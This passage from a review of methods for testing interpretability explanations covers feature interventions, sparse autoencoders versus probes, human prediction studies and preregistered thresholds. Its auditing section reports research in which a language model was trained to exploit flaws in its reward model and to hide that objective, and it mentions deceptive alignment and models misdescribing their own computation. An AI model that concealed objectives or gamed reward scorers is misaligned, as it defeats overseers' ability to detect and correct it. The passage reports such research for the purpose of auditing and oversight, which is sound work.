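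Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues settled the features' labels and groupings before testing this hypothesis by changing features in the original model. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their case studies from these successes. The table below lists some of the predictions.

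| Intervention | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "Texas" features with "California" features when the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas | "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" | As forecast |
| Replace "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, in English, French and Chinese | A synonym of "small" in the right language | As forecast, but only at high strength |
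| Add features for "rabbit" or "green" before the second line of 25 random poems | The line ends with the added word | 70% of cases |
| Add "known answer" features when the prompt asks which sport an unfamiliar person plays | The model invents an answer | As forecast |
| Add "unknown name" features when the prompt asks about Michael Jordan | The model declines to answer | It did not decline |

The poems also provide an example of a failed hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise each line and find a rhyme at the end. Instead, the graph for a couplet ending in "rabbit" contained features for that word at the line break, before the second line began. If the model uses these features to plan, changing them at the line break, but not at other positions, should affect the ending. Both predictions were correct for this couplet. But Lindsey and colleagues found such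 features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the features.

While studying sums such as 36 + 59, researchers found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature was also active in a very different kind of text, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The researchers predicted that a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 would change the year's last digit to 8, and the model wrote 1998. They predicted this new digit, but not the original feature's activity in the citation, which they noticed while reading texts that activated it.

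Agreement between a graph and an experiment does not always support the graph. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations before a chosen layer at set values, so effects on features in those layers match the graph's direct effects by construction. They therefore put most trust in changes to the model's output.

Most of these forecasts concern a modified model, and some interventions used activations several times stronger than normal. The synonym features, for example, needed about four times their usual strength to take effect. Such an intervention might work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use, which is also the concern in the dispute over patching a direction.

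An explanation of hallucination comes closer to predicting the unmodified model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues propose that "can't answer" features are active by default and that features for familiar people or topics suppress them. The model should therefore risk inventing an answer when it recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active on this prompt, as the explanation predicts, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer.

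But the researchers already knew about the error when they checked the features. A stricter test would measure these features for a new list of half-familiar names and predict which answers the model will invent. For comparison, someone without access to the features could make predictions from how often each name appears online.

### Searching for a planted objective

In a blind audit, researchers hide an objective in a model and ask investigators to find it. Unlike in most interpretability studies, the researchers know the right answer and the investigators do not.

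In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

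This result does not show that interpretability was necessary. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also questioned the model and searched the training data, which included documents about the flaws. They had two advantages over the fourth team, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck.

To find out what a tool contributes, researchers need to vary the tool and keep everything else the same. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) did this with *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that direct questions do not reveal. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and collect its replies, especially when another model generated many varied prompts. Some tools that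 produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent find the behaviour.

A model questioned about its own mechanism can give a wrong account even when nobody has trained it to hide anything. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. The attribution graph instead shows one pathway that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit.

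Defenders of internal tools can also reply that planted behaviours are too easy to bring out with prompts. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide different goals. If internal tools are most valuable in such cases, their advantage over questioning the model should grow as researchers train models to conceal a behaviour more thoroughly. This prediction can be tested, but successes on models that conceal the behaviour poorly cannot confirm it.

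### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Researchers can also compare a complicated interpretability method with a simple one. If the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) match the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to recognise a concept in new data, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a linear probe trained on all the activations.

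The results for SAEs have mostly been negative. Lee and colleagues report that SAEs looked promising with scarce or corrupted data, but often failed on data unlike the training set. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested them on 113 datasets under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced categories, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE classifiers did best on some datasets. But when the researchers had to choose a method before seeing the test results, adding SAEs to the available methods did not consistently improve accuracy.

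The order of these steps matters. Suppose two methods are equally good and each has some random error. Anyone who runs both on the test data and reports the better score for each dataset will seem to benefit from the second method, even though it adds nothing.

A team at Google DeepMind found a similar weakness in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful requests. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on types of request absent from its training data. A classifier restricted to about 20 SAE features did well on familiar types but clearly worse on new ones. If SAE features captured the general concept of harm and the probe had learned superficial patterns, the SAE classifier should have generalised better than the probe.

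These results are evidence against the claim that translating activations into SAE features makes forecasts on new data more reliable. They do not show that examining a model's internals is useless, since a linear probe also uses the model's activations. SAEs may still give researchers ideas that a probe cannot, because a researcher has to decide in advance what a probe should detect. Lee and colleagues mention that SAEs can help uncover mislabelled examples, though Kantamneni and colleagues obtained similar results there with simpler methods.

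### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An explanation that gives people a correct understanding of a network should help them predict its answers. Experiments on this question began with image networks, and Leavitt and Morcos used two of these experiments to argue against saliency maps.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017) asked people to predict how a network would answer questions about photographs. People's predictions improved after they saw a few examples with the network's answers, but not when they were shown the network's confidence or a heatmap of where it was attending.

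Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) compared people who saw saliency maps for an image classifier with people who did not. The maps helped people notice some of the features the classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers for new images.

Researchers have run similar tests on explanations that language models write themselves. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it will also say penguins can fly. When Chen and colleagues checked such inferences against the models' answers, the explanations often led to wrong predictions. The more plausible explanations were not more accurate, so the difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters here too.

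These written explanations come from the model, not from an interpretability method, but the same design would work for circuits and feature labels. One group would study a circuit diagram, and another would spend the same time studying examples of the model's behaviour. Both would then predict the model's answers to new prompts. The simulation scores for neuron labels are a similar test, but they measure how well a label predicts a neuron's activations, not what the model writes.

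### Thresholds fixed in advance

Looking at the results before choosing a threshold makes a test easy to pass, and researchers usually have other choices to make as well. Suppose a researcher can choose among five layers, four measures of the effect and three sets of prompts. That makes 60 possible analyses. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

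$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

This is a problem even if the researcher does not run all 60 and only looks at the data, then continues with whichever layer seems promising.

Lee and colleagues suggest that if a translation model's features for gender and profession are entangled, researchers could predict that it will make mistakes about female doctors, even if nobody has seen it do so. But entanglement could be measured in several ways, such as by the angle between two groups of directions or the distance between two clusters of activations. Each measure gives a different prediction, so researchers have to choose one before checking the translations.

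In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann set numerical pass marks before analysing a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 weights. The network processes sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position it outputs the type of bracket, how many brackets are still open and whether the sequence has been valid so far. McCann wrote down the algorithm that the network seems to implement, then trained four more networks on the same task to test whether the explanation also held for other training runs. These networks had the same input and output weights, but their other weights started from different values.

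| Measure | Pass mark | Original network | Four other training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in output probabilities | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 (three passed) |
| Largest difference in weights after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of removing components | Above 0.99 | Over 0.999 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The original network passed the tests on weights and component effects, but McCann calls these passes trivial. The detailed version of the explanation is the trained network itself with a role assigned to each part, so its weights cannot differ. The method used to predict the component effects also guarantees agreement with the measurements, apart from small numerical errors. Setting a pass mark in advance therefore does not make a test severe if the explanation cannot fail it.

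The network failed the test of output probabilities, with a difference of 0.00017, or 1.74 times the fixed threshold. Without that threshold, the difference might have looked like a success. McCann reports a near miss and traces most of it to the count of open brackets. The size of the miss is also informative, because the difference became nearly 1,000 times as large when McCann deliberately damaged the part of the network that provides this count.

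The forecast across training runs failed most clearly. The effects of removing components from the original network poorly predicted the effects in the other networks, although all of them did the task well. Each correlation is uncertain because it is based on only ten components. But even for the highest, 0.69, the upper limit of a standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.92, well below the pass mark.

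McCann responded with a new hypothesis, that the networks perform the same computation in different coordinates. If so, an SAE trained on one network should fail on another but work again after a single rotation of the activations. This happened in the small networks. The prediction also held in nine separately trained Pythia language models, which were larger, with about 70 million weights each, and trained on different data from the small networks. Without the rotation, reconstructions in the middle and later layers were worse than always guessing the average activation. With it, the SAE recovered 85% to 99% of the variation.

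However, the rotation cannot explain why the forecast of component effects failed, because removing a component changes the output by the same amount whichever coordinates a researcher uses to describe the activations. Either the networks from different training runs distribute computation differently across their components, or the alignment matched the wrong components.
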